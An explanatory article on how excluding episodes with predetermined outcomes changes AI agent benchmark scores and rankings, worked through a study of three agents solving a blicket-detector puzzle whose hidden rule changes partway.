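# Scoring AI agents only on episodes that test reasoning: what changes when predetermined outcomes are excluded

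## What does it mean for an episode's outcome to be predetermined?

A benchmark for AI agents is a collection of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, or episode, right or wrong. The outcome of an episode is predetermined when the mark doesn't depend on how well the agent reasons. For example, a faulty marking rule may reject every answer, or the agent may stop working before the one fact it needs appears. Evaluators have to decide whether to count such episodes in the agent's score. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, excluded them from their main measure when they tested how well agents learn cause and effect.

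### Agents, episodes and step budgets

Unlike a chatbot that answers a multiple-choice question and is finished, an agent works in a loop. It takes an action, sees what happened and picks the next action, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This is roughly the definition in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators. An agent's early actions determine what it sees later, so two agents with the same task can end up answering from different evidence.

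An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from its first action until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial and the full record of it a transcript. Anthropic runs several trials per task because the same agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. At the end of each run, a *grader*, often a piece of code, checks what the agent produced. For example, an agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

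Agents do not always reach an answer. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that act in simulated physical environments. An episode ends when the agent files a report, makes too many invalid moves, or uses up its *step budget*, the maximum number of actions it may take. An agent that runs out of steps without reporting fails.

The size of that budget is a design choice that can change scores substantially. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents working on 3D scenes, scored existing runs as if they had stopped at various budgets between 10 and 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the smallest budget to the largest, and the agents' ranking changed as the budget grew. Camera tasks gained 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with articulated (jointed) objects hardly changed.

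### Someone chose the denominator

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual accuracy figure as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. The numerator is mostly a simple count, but the denominator depends on a decision about which items to include.

An agent's accuracy depends on which episodes are counted, even when its behavior is the same. Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes. It gets 54 right and 26 wrong, runs out of time in 10, refuses to start 6, and loses 4 to a server crash. Its accuracy over all episodes is 54/100, or 54%. Excluding the crashes, which weren't the agent's fault, raises it to 54/96, or 56%. Excluding the refusals as well raises it to 54/90, or 60%, and also excluding the timeouts raises it to 54/80, or 67.5%.

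Published evaluations differ in which runs they exclude and how they score timeouts. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tests small agents that try to repair faults in public software, and counts any run that ends at a limit or without a patch (a proposed code change) as unsolved. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of agents on pathogen genomics, excludes refusals from its pass rate but counts timeouts as wrong, on the grounds that experts with the right method finish well within the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) includes an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a suite of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line. The analysis excludes failures of the test machinery, which make up roughly 27% of all trials, but keeps timeouts and grades whatever state the agent left behind. Of those timeouts, 11.8% pass.

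There is a sensible reason for each rule, but the resulting percentages measure different quantities, so they aren't directly comparable. NIST holds that no single formula suits every evaluation, and that evaluators should choose a measure that fits their goals and define it explicitly. NAAIMES likewise lists the choice of items to include as part of an evaluation's protocol.

*Raw accuracy* is the fraction of all episodes that are correct. *Conditional accuracy* is the fraction correct among only the episodes that meet a stated condition. Excluding predetermined episodes turns a raw accuracy into a conditional one, so the score depends on how "predetermined" is defined.

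### Three meanings of "predetermined"

Sometimes the task fixes the outcome for every agent. Imagine a task that asks for a sales total in a text file, and a grader that, through a slip in its code, deletes the file before reading it. Every agent fails. Or imagine a task to remove duplicate entries from an address list that has no duplicates. An agent that does nothing at all passes. (An agent could still fail by wrecking the list, so even this example is not quite watertight.)

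*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for the flaws in these two tasks. The deleted-file task lacks *outcome validity*, which requires that the grade indicate success. The clean-address-list task lacks *task validity*, which requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Agents also pass by doing nothing in practice. The paper reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the tasks in one airline customer-service benchmark.

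Evaluators can look for such faults without testing any agents. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, describe two control runs. One executes the task author's reference solution, which should pass, and the other submits an empty solution, which should fail. An unexpected result in either run suggests a fault in the task. However, a passing reference solution shows only that the grader accepts one route, and a failing empty solution shows only that an agent cannot pass by submitting nothing.

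An agent can also determine the outcome by what it does earlier in the episode. Suppose an agent has to find a shop's opening hours. The first page of the shop's website lists them, but the second page has a notice that they changed last Monday. An agent that answers after reading only the first page will be wrong, however carefully it reasons about that page. If the benchmark includes another shop with no such notice, an agent that stops after the first page will be right, even without careful reasoning. Neither task forced the result, because a different agent, or the same agent on another run, might have opened the second page. Alderete and colleagues set aside episodes of this sort, in which the agent answered before a hidden rule had changed or just as it changed.

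An outcome can also be called predetermined in a weaker sense, when it has not varied so far. For example, if four agents each find the cheapest of three train fares, the task looks like a certain pass, but a fifth agent could still fail by adding the booking fee twice.

Items like this are common. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave twelve language models 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so 148 questions (36.5%) did not separate any pair of models, though a thirteenth model could change that count. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models of one family from weakest to strongest and fitted a curve to their accuracy on each item. The curve was flat across the whole ranking for 61.93% of the items in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. They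 interpret their results as applying only to the models they used.

Repeated runs of a single agent leave the same doubt. Nguyen reports that an unchanged agent, run eight times on each of 128 software tasks, never solved 83 of them and solved 10 every time. The agent may well be able to solve some of the 83, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight independent runs in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

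A pass rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether a task is broken or merely hard. Anthropic says that when the strongest models score 0% over many trials, the task is most often broken. But when Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent had honestly passed, they judged 78 to be credible unsolved tasks. The reference solution failed in 14, and infrastructure failures dominated in 8. Most of the others lacked enough evidence for a verdict. The figure of 78 is uncertain, because 53 of those tasks had only one recorded run of the reference solution. Even so, an evaluator who deleted every task with a zero pass rate would probably discard many valid ones.

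Probability makes the differences more exact. Let *p* be the chance that an episode ends with a correct mark.

- If the task fixes the outcome, *p* is 0 or 1 from the start, whichever agent is at work.
- If the agent fixes it, *p* begins somewhere in between and reaches 0 or 1 at a particular step, such as the moment the agent decides to answer from the first page alone.
- If the outcome has merely not varied so far, the observed frequency is 0 or 1, but *p* may lie well inside that range.

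These cases require different evidence. Control runs can reveal a faulty task. When every run so far has ended the same way, testing more agents or doing more runs can produce a different result. Someone has to read the transcript to see whether the agent's own actions made success impossible.

Once an agent has submitted its answer, *p* is 0 or 1 in every episode. That includes episodes where the agent had all the evidence and reasoned badly from it, which evaluators would want to keep. So an evaluator who calls an episode predetermined because of the agent's earlier conduct has to name the step at which the outcome became fixed and explain why the choices before that step were not part of the reasoning under test. In the shop example, deciding whether to open the second page arguably was part of that reasoning.

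### The identity linking raw and conditional accuracy

Suppose an evaluator has settled on a definition and sorted *n* episodes into groups. *C* of them are always correct and *W* are always wrong. The remaining *E* are eligible, meaning that their outcome was still open, and the agent got *K* of these right. The total number of correct episodes is *C* + *K*, so raw accuracy is (*C* + *K*)/*n*. Splitting the fraction, then multiplying and dividing the second part by *E*, gives:

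raw accuracy = *C*/*n* + (*E*/*n*) × (*K*/*E*)

Raw accuracy equals the share of always-correct episodes, plus the share of eligible episodes times the accuracy among them. Always-wrong episodes add zero but still count toward *n*, so they lower raw accuracy. The equation is exact if every episode belongs to exactly one group, at least one episode is eligible, and the agent gets every always-correct episode right and every always-wrong episode wrong.

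If 20 of 100 episodes are always correct, 20 are always wrong, and the agent gets 45 of the 60 eligible episodes right, its accuracy on eligible episodes is 45/60, or 75%. Its raw accuracy is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65, or 65%. Eligible accuracy can be calculated from raw accuracy as (0.65 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.75. Both conversions require the share of episodes that are always correct (20%) and the share that are eligible (60%), so a reader who has only the 75% cannot calculate the 65%.

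### Why exclude such episodes, and what the exclusion leaves open

Suppose the same agent runs another 100 episodes and has worse luck. Again 20 are always correct, but now 32 are always wrong and only 48 are eligible, of which the agent gets 36 right. Its accuracy on eligible episodes is still 75%. Raw accuracy falls nine points to 0.20 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.56, even though the agent reasoned just as well on the eligible episodes.

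The main reason to exclude predetermined episodes is that they add noise, which can obscure what an evaluator wants to measure. Alderete and colleagues saw one agent's raw accuracy go from 76.7% to 93.3% to 90.0% over three batches, and they attributed the swings to chance variation in how many episodes ended at an unlucky moment. It also seems unfair to mark an agent down when the grader deletes its work, or to give it credit for an address list that was already clean.

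The argument for excluding predetermined episodes is hard to fault when the task itself fixes the outcome, because the evaluator removes the same tasks for every agent and scores them all on the rest. If the outcome just hasn't varied so far, the selection depends on which agents have been tested, and a new agent that gets a different outcome can bring a task back in.

Excluding episodes is different when the agent's own behavior fixed the outcome, because that behavior then determines which tasks are scored. Suppose one agent opens the second page of the shop's website in 90 of 100 tasks and another opens it in 30. If only the episodes with a second page count, the first agent is scored on 90 tasks and the second on 30. Those 30 may differ from the rest. For example, the second agent might open the second page only when the first looks out of date, in which case it would be scored on the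 tasks where the trick is easiest to spot.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports the share of answered runs in which agents commit violations. The paper acknowledges that leaving out unanswered runs favours a model that refuses to start a hard task, and it lists the number of unanswered runs beside each rate so that readers can correct for this.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A score that excludes episodes with predetermined outcomes does not quite measure either, because it leaves out part of the benchmark and the agent's own behaviour partly determines which part. Anyone comparing two such scores needs to know whose behaviour determined which episodes remain, and whether the same kind of episode remains for both agents.

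## How does the reasoning-eligible measure work in the study that introduced it?

Alderete and colleagues designed the reasoning-eligible measure for a puzzle in which an agent experiments with a machine to work out the rule for turning it on. If the agent experiments for long enough, the rule changes without warning, and from then on only the new rule is the right answer. The measure counts an episode only if the agent triggers that change and then turns the machine on again.

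### The blicket detector

The puzzle comes from child psychology. In 2000 the psychologists Gopnik and Sobel introduced a machine that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. They called those objects *blickets*, a made-up word, and asked children to identify them. Psychologists have since used versions of the machine to study how people learn about cause and effect.

A hidden rule determines when the machine comes on. Under a *disjunctive* rule, any single blicket is enough. Under a *conjunctive* rule, every blicket has to be on the machine at once. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gives an example of a conjunctive machine that comes on only when A and B are both on it, with or without C, which is not a blicket. An agent that puts every object on the machine will therefore see it come on without learning which objects mattered.

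Conjunctive rules are harder to find because, when A and B together switch the machine on, it takes more tests to tell whether both are necessary or one would have been enough. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults tried any combinations they liked on a four-object version. Of the 51 people with a disjunctive machine, 48 found both the objects and the rule, compared with 34 of the 51 with a conjunctive machine. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in language model agents, which reliably worked out disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones.

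A learner has to work out both which objects are blickets and what kind of rule the machine follows. Psychologists call a belief about the kind of rule an *overhypothesis*. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) introduced the virtual machine that Alderete and colleagues extended. In that study, the overhypothesis concerned how many objects it takes to light the machine. Alderete and colleagues wanted to test a more basic assumption, that the machine has one rule and keeps it. They also needed a harder puzzle, because all of their agents scored 100% in every run when the rule stayed fixed.

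### One episode, action by action

The study's harder version, the *hidden moderator* condition, begins with a conjunctive rule, such as one that requires A and B together. Each time the machine comes on counts as an *activation*. The rule changes without notice after *N* activations, where *N* is called the *switch point*. In the easier runs the new rule is disjunctive, and in the paper's example C alone now turns the machine on.

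The table follows an invented episode with five objects, A to E, and a switch point of 3.

| Action | On the machine | Machine | Activations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Place A | A | off | 0 |
| 2. Place B | A, B | on | 1 |
| 3. Remove A | B | off | 1 |
| 4. Place A | A, B | on | 2 |
| 5. Remove B | A | off | 2 |
| 6. Place B | A, B | on | 3 (the rule changes) |
| 7. Remove B | A | off | 3 |
| 8. Place B | A, B | off | 3 |
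| 9. Place C | A, B, C | on | 4 |

The agent sees whether the machine is on after each action. It gets no information about the switch point, and its instructions don't mention that the rule could change.

Suppose the agent answers "conjunctive, A and B" after action 3. The answer is correct, and no other fits the evidence, because neither object works alone and the two work together without C, D or E. Under the two kinds of rule in its instructions, the agent doesn't need to test C, D and E as well, although Alderete and colleagues write that it must. An agent that gives the same answer after action 6 has better evidence for it but is wrong, because its third activation has just changed the rule.

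If the agent continues, it learns nothing from action 7, since A alone did nothing before either. At action 8, it finds that A and B have stopped working. The activation count is still 3, so an agent that gave up here would be grouped with one that stopped after action 6, despite having seen the old rule fail. Action 9 produces the fourth activation and makes the episode reasoning-eligible. The agent can then take off A and B, find that C keeps the machine on by itself, and check that D and E do nothing. The correct answer is now "disjunctive, C". With a single blicket, the two kinds of rule predict the same readings, so no experiment could separate them. But the agents rarely failed this version, so they evidently chose "disjunctive" anyway.

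### Three agents built on one model

Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all of which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, now several generations old, to reason and act. In the main five-object runs, each agent had 75 actions, and placing or removing an object used one. An agent got credit only if it named exactly the right objects (the "blickets") and the right kind of rule, and running out of actions counted as a failure. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), this is stricter than the original experiments with people, who had to identify the blickets but didn't have to state the rule.

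The first agent, *Base*, gets only a description of the task. It covers the five objects, the two kinds of rule and the goal.

The second agent, *CG*, also gets a *context graph*, a fixed map of four stages of exploration. The agent starts by testing objects one at a time, moves on to combinations, then stops to weigh the evidence, and finally designs a test to confirm its answer. At every step, the system adds the current stage to the agent's prompt, along with an objective, some guidelines and the permitted moves to other stages. The agent states when it wants to move, and the software checks that the move is permitted.

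The third agent, *CG+DB*, adds four *dynamic behaviors*, which are monitors that watch the episode as it unfolds. They look for a lack of progress, for signs that the order of placement matters, for randomness, and for a change of rule. The rule-change monitor works as follows:

1. It waits until at least 10 steps have passed.
2. It sends a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the last five messages and a summary of the exploration so far. It asks whether a rule that used to work has stopped working.
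3. Haiku replies with a score from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 6, and no other monitor scores clearly higher, the monitor fires. Each monitor can fire only once per episode.
4. The system adds a new stage to the map, for investigating rule changes, and notifies the agent that "The causal rule appears to have changed."

Each agent has everything the previous one had plus one component, so the study attributes any difference between neighbors to the added component. That is reasonable, but each component adds more than one thing. The context graph reaches the model as text that includes advice Base never sees, such as a guideline to consider what else might matter when a configuration that should work doesn't. None of the three agents received this advice without the graph, so the experiment can't show whether the graph helped or just the advice. Similarly, CG+DB receives a notification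 of the fact that the puzzle hides, from a monitor the designers wrote in advance, knowing that rules would change. The paper acknowledges that the agent selects from a ready-made list of possible surprises and doesn't come up with new ones.

All four authors list Amigo AI as an affiliation (two also list a university or research institute). Amigo sells AI agents for healthcare conversations, and the study's two components are part of the product. On the company's website, Khokhar (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes context graphs as a proprietary architecture with action, decision and reflection states, the same three types as in the study. Uhm (2025), in *Why Most Healthcare AI Can't Handle Real Patient Conversations*, says dynamic behaviors allow Amigo's agents to exercise clinical judgment. The company therefore has a commercial interest in both components doing well, which doesn't make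 the counts wrong but is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment.

### How the authors sort the episodes

The number of activations at the end of an episode determines its group:

- A *pre-switch* episode has fewer than *N* activations. The rule never changed, so the original answer is still correct.
- An *exactly-N* episode has *N* activations. The last one changed the rule, so the original answer is wrong.
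- A *reasoning-eligible* episode has more than *N* activations. The rule changed and the agent has since seen the machine come on under the new rule.

*Reasoning-eligible accuracy* is the conditional accuracy that counts only the reasoning-eligible episodes.

In the two excluded groups, agents got every pre-switch episode right and every exactly-N episode wrong, with or without the added components. The paper calls the pre-switch successes trivial because the agent never faced the change that the condition is meant to test. It calls the exactly-N episodes a structural trap because the agent's own last experiment makes its answer false before it has seen any sign of trouble. For these reasons, the paper uses reasoning-eligible accuracy as its primary measure, though this choice was made only after an early run exposed the trap. It recommends the same sorting for any evaluation in which something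 hidden changes partway through.

### Results with an easy new rule

Three batches of episodes, Runs 03, 04 and 06, used a switch point of 3 and the easy disjunctive rule after the switch. Together, they contain 110 episodes per agent. Base got 96 right (87.3%), CG got 85 (77.3%) and CG+DB got 98 (89.1%).

The agents scored almost the same on reasoning-eligible episodes. Base got 79 of 81 right (97.5%), CG 74 of 75 (98.7%) and CG+DB 94 of 96 (97.9%). Once an agent had seen the machine respond to the new rule, it nearly always found the answer. The raw scores differ mainly because the agents fell into the trap at different rates, with 12 exactly-N episodes for Base, 24 for CG and 10 for CG+DB.

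The study emphasizes the raw difference between CG+DB and CG, which has a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.015. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally likely to succeed. A one-tailed value counts only differences in the predicted direction.) But the comparison with the plain model would matter most to someone choosing an agent, and the complete system gained two episodes in 110 over that model. The context graph alone (CG) scored ten points lower than the plain model (Base), although that drop could be chance (*p* = 0.077).

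### Results with a harder new rule

Under the easy rule, all three agents scored close to 100% on eligible episodes, so their scores couldn't show whether any of them reasoned better than the others. The study therefore used a new conjunctive rule with three blickets, C, D and E. Five objects contain ten possible triples, so the agent has to search systematically. A smaller batch, Run 07, had suggested that this rule would separate the agents, since CG+DB got all its eligible episodes right and Base got 80% right.

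Run 08 was the main comparison, with 50 episodes per agent at 75 actions each. The paper doesn't state the switch point for this run. The pre-switch row below is calculated from the published counts (50 − 7 − 30 = 13, 50 − 14 − 33 = 3 and 50 − 3 − 43 = 4).

| Run 08 | Base | CG | CG+DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch episodes (all correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactly-N episodes (all wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
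| Reasoning-eligible episodes | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Correct among reasoning-eligible | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 73.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Raw accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |

CG has the lowest raw accuracy of the three, but its reasoning-eligible accuracy is more than 20 points above Base's. CG got 34 of its 50 episodes right, of which 31 were eligible and 3 were pre-switch. Its 14 exactly-N episodes lower only its raw score. Base got 9 fewer eligible episodes right than CG, but it also got 13 episodes right in which the rule never changed.

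The wrong answers differ too. All 24 exactly-N episodes ended with the old answer, A and B, and no eligible episode did. Base named all five objects in each of its 8 eligible failures. Those five do turn the machine on, because they include C, D and E, so Base had found a combination that worked but hadn't removed the objects that weren't needed. CG and CG+DB each failed twice on eligible episodes. CG named too many objects once and ran out of actions once, and CG+DB named too many objects both times.

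The study compares the agents using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these. Reasoning-eligible accuracy differed significantly between Base and CG (*p* = 0.038) but not between CG and CG+DB (*p* = 1.000), so there is no sign that the monitors helped once an episode was eligible. The number of exactly-N episodes fell from 14 with CG to 3 with CG+DB (*p* = 0.003), and the odds of ending in the trap were 6.09 times as high without the monitors (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 22.82). The difference between Base and CG+DB, 7 episodes against 3, was not significant (*p* = 0.159).

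The two exactly-N *p*-values are one-tailed, although the paper doesn't label them as such and gives two-sided tests as its norm for new analyses. The published counts are enough to check this. Of 100 episodes split evenly between CG and CG+DB, 17 were exactly-N. If the monitors made no difference, the probability that CG+DB would have 3 or fewer of the 17 is 0.0032. This is the sum of C(50, *k*) × C(50, 17 − *k*) / C(100, 17) for *k* from 0 to 3, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The groups are the same size, so the two-sided value is double, about 0.006. The difference is still unlikely to be chance, and it is better supported than the accuracy gain from the context graph.

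### What the authors conclude

Alderete and colleagues conclude that the context graph improves reasoning after the rule has changed, while the monitors stop the agent from answering too soon. They attribute 94% of the gain in reasoning-eligible accuracy to the graph. Accuracy rises by 95.3 − 73.3 = 22.0 points from Base to CG+DB and by 93.9 − 73.3 = 20.6 points from Base to CG, and 20.6 is 94% of 22.0.

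That percentage is very uncertain because CG had only 33 eligible episodes. If CG had got one more wrong, its accuracy would have been 30/33, or 90.9%, and its share would have fallen to 17.6/22.0, or 80%. With one more right, its accuracy would have been 32/33, or 97.0%, and its share 23.6/22.0, or 107%. (These are calculations from the published counts.) The remaining 6% isn't much of a finding either, because CG and CG+DB each got two eligible episodes wrong, and CG+DB scores higher only because it had 43 eligible episodes instead of 33. The share also applies only to the conditional measure. In raw accuracy, the graph added nothing and the whole gain came with the monitors.

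The claim about the monitors has firmer support, because adding them cut the number of exactly-N episodes from 14 to 3. It is less clear how the monitors did this. The study points to the rule-change monitor, which had fired in all 132 post-switch episodes that CG+DB solved in five earlier datasets, and calls its firing a necessary condition for adapting to the new rule. That can be true only for CG+DB, since Base has no monitors and solved 79 of its 81 eligible episodes in the pooled runs.

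The published counts imply that the monitor fired in all of CG+DB's eligible episodes (28 in Run 03 and 23 in Run 04) and in none of its exactly-N episodes (2 in Run 03 and 4 in Run 04). The notification may have kept the agent exploring, but the record also fits an agent that kept exploring for some other reason, since it would then have seen the old rule fail, which triggers the monitor. If the monitor does rescue agents from the trap, those agents must have seen the old rule fail before they would otherwise have answered, which is hard to reconcile with the description of exactly-N episodes as having no warning.

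The authors call the two contributions orthogonal, meaning that each affects one kind of failure and leaves the other alone. They acknowledge that the monitors need a context graph to modify, so no agent had monitors without a graph. The experiment therefore can't show what the monitors would do by themselves, or whether they matter mainly because the graph creates a problem for them to solve. Adding the graph also doubled the number of exactly-N episodes from 7 to 14. The authors attribute this to its thoroughness: CG explored enough to trigger the change in 94% of episodes, against 74% for Base, but then often answered straight away. CG was already at 93.9% on reasoning, which left the monitors little to improve. The authors treat whether monitors can improve reasoning on harder versions of the task as an open question.

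The study provides some evidence that the components don't simply raise scores in every condition. In another condition, the machine responded to the right objects only 70% of the time, and the three agents scored between 73% and 77%. The randomness monitor fired in 77% of those episodes, so the system often detected the problem, but this didn't raise the score. When the order of placement mattered, CG+DB scored 30% and Base 20%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.276).

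### Tests on other and newer models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no replication of the study on newer models, no published reply and no later version. The code the authors promised to release once the paper was accepted doesn't seem to be public either.

Samiei and colleagues ran the closest independent test, in which six language models and a group of people worked with a four-object machine. Each model had 24 attempts at each kind of rule, chose when to stop testing, and had to identify both the objects and the rule correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5, without a context graph or monitors, solved 22 of 24 conjunctive puzzles and all 24 disjunctive ones. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, solved 1 conjunctive puzzle and 11 disjunctive ones. The rules in this test never changed, so the results aren't evidence about the trap. They do suggest that a strong model can find a two-blicket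 conjunctive rule without help, which is consistent with Base's perfect score when the rule stayed fixed.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule without notice and tests much newer models, but its task is different. The agent chooses one of four actions for each of a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare, and it can run its own tests along the way to learn how the cases work. Choosing at random scores 0%, always choosing the best action scores 100%, and good but not ideal choices earn partial credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. When the researchers kept the rule fixed, scores rose by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol barely changed.

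Unannounced rule changes therefore still reduce the performance of some recent models a lot and others very little. It is unknown whether a context graph or monitors would help any of them on the blicket task. Alderete and colleagues predict that their components help more when the underlying model is weaker. If so, the gains they measured with Sonnet 4.5 would be smaller on a current model.

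## What does excluding episodes do to scores and rankings?

In Run 08, CG scored below Base in raw accuracy but well above it in reasoning-eligible accuracy. Excluding episodes can change the ranking like this when it removes more of one agent's episodes than another's. If it removes the same tasks for every agent, and each of those tasks always ends the same way, the ranking stays the same and the gaps between scores widen.

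### When the same tasks drop out for every agent

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks. Every agent gets *C* of them right and *W* of them wrong, which leaves *E* eligible tasks. The identity that links raw and conditional accuracy then has the same two constants for every agent:

raw accuracy = *C*/*n* + (*E*/*n*) × conditional accuracy

This is a straight line that slopes upward, so the agent with the higher conditional accuracy also has the higher raw accuracy. Subtracting one agent's score from another's cancels *C*/*n*:

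raw gap = (*E*/*n*) × conditional gap

The conditional gap is therefore *n*/*E* times the raw gap. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are always scored right and 10 always wrong, and that two agents score 55 and 62. Both scores include the 20 tasks that are always right, so on the other 70 the agents get 35 (50%) and 42 (60%). The gap grows from 7 points to 10 (7 × 100/70), although the better agent is still ahead by seven tasks.

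The evidence for that lead doesn't get any stronger either, at least under a test that compares the agents task by task. McNemar's test looks only at the tasks that one agent got right and the other got wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses the test to compare models, gives the statistic as:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of tasks that only the better agent solved, and *c* is the number that only the weaker agent solved. Suppose *b* is 12 and *c* is 5. Then χ² is (7 − 1)²/17, or 2.12, and the *p*-value is about 0.15. Deleting the 30 fixed tasks cuts the number on which the agents agree from 83 to 53, but the formula doesn't use that number, so the *p*-value stays the same.

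Fisher's exact test, which is unpaired, behaves differently because it uses only the totals. Its two-sided *p*-value falls from 0.39 (55 against 62 out of 100) to 0.31 (35 against 42 out of 70). An evaluator who uses it gets slightly stronger-looking evidence just by deleting tasks on which the agents can't differ.

How much a score gap widens depends on how many episodes the evaluator excludes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an invented example of 20 tasks. Two methods both solve 7 and both fail 4, one method alone solves 8, and the other alone solves 1. The accuracies are 15/20 (75%) and 8/20 (40%), a gap of 35 points. Excluding the 11 tasks on which the methods agree would change the accuracies to 8/9 (89%) and 1/9 (11%), a gap of 78 points. The exact McNemar *p*-value is 0.039 in both cases. Readers need to know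 what fraction of the tasks was excluded to judge the size of a conditional gap.

The guarantee about rankings also requires the excluded outcomes to be fixed. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) reanalyzed AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks in four parts. One of the four agents had no runs in the visual part, so Huang dropped that part for all of them and gave the other three parts equal weight. The order didn't change, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o grew from 1.1 points (33.9 − 32.8) to 2.4 (30.0 − 27.6). But the order could have changed, because success on the dropped tasks varied from agent to agent. GPT-4o did best on them, and with a large enough advantage there, it would have led before the exclusion and perhaps trailed after it.

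Changing the weight of tasks that every agent has attempted usually has a limited effect on rankings. Huang also gave each code repository equal weight in scoring the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Of the 45 gaps between pairs of entries, 38 changed by at least one point and 7 by at least five. But only one comparison met Huang's criteria for depending on the weighting, and 39 were too uncertain or too close to name a winner.

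### When each agent loses different episodes

In Run 08, the number of excluded episodes varied from agent to agent, so each agent has its own line. In percentage points, with *q* for reasoning-eligible accuracy, the published counts give:

- Base: raw accuracy = 26 + 0.60 × *q*
- CG: raw accuracy = 6 + 0.66 × *q*
- CG+DB: raw accuracy = 8 + 0.86 × *q*

The constants are the shares of pre-switch episodes (13/50, 3/50 and 4/50), and the slopes are the eligibility rates (30/50, 33/50 and 43/50). Substituting 73.3, 93.9 and 95.3 for *q* gives the raw scores of 70, 68 and 90.

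If Base and CG were both *q* percent accurate on eligible episodes, Base's raw score would still be higher by 20 − 0.06 × *q* points, which is between 14 and 20. With its mix of episodes, CG couldn't have scored above 72% even by getting every eligible episode right. CG was 20.6 points more accurate than Base on eligible episodes, which was almost enough to offset Base's advantage from its mix of episodes.

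The argument about McNemar's test also fails here. Suppose two agents attempt the same 50 tasks, and 30 are eligible for one and 33 for the other. The agents might have as few as 13 eligible tasks in common (30 + 33 − 50), and a paired test could use only those.

### Run 08 under four measures

Raw and reasoning-eligible accuracy aren't the only ways to score these episodes. Two other measures come from the same counts and differ in what they do with the episodes that the study excludes:

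- *Raw accuracy* asks how often the agent's final answer matches the rule in force when it answers.
- *Post-switch accuracy* asks how often the agent finds the new rule once it has triggered the change. It leaves out pre-switch episodes but counts exactly-N episodes as failures.
- The *new-rule rate* asks how often an agent that is given the task triggers the change and works out the new rule. It counts both pre-switch and exactly-N episodes as failures.
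- *Reasoning-eligible accuracy* asks how often the agent finds the new rule once it has seen the machine come on under it.

Alderete and colleagues report the raw and reasoning-eligible percentages. The other two rows and most of the last column are calculated from their counts. The last column shows how much of the gain from Base to CG+DB was already present with the context graph alone.

| Run 08 | Base | CG | CG+DB | Graph's share of the gain |
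|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 35/50 (70%) | 34/50 (68%) | 45/50 (90%) | −10% |
| Post-switch accuracy | 22/37 (59.5%) | 31/47 (66.0%) | 41/46 (89.1%) | 22% |
| New-rule rate | 22/50 (44%) | 31/50 (62%) | 41/50 (82%) | 47% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 22/30 (73.3%) | 31/33 (93.9%) | 41/43 (95.3%) | 94% |

The shares are −2/20 (−10%), 6.5/29.7 (22%), 18/38 (47%) and 20.6/22.0 (94%). The first is negative because accuracy fell by 2 points when the designers added the graph, then rose by 22 when they added the monitors, for a net gain of 20 points.

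Depending on the measure, the same 150 episodes show the graph contributing nearly everything, about half, or a negative amount, even though the counts are all correct. Huang uses the statistical term *estimand* for the quantity that a score is meant to estimate, and warns against assuming that a ranking under one estimand holds under another. Of the measures in the table, the study's figure of 94% is correct only for reasoning-eligible accuracy.

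Fisher's exact test shows which of these differences could easily be due to chance. The *p*-values below are two-sided and are calculated from the counts in the table above.

| Run 08, two-sided *p* | Base and CG | CG and CG+DB | Base and CG+DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 1.00 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Post-switch accuracy | 0.65 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| New-rule rate | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.0002 |
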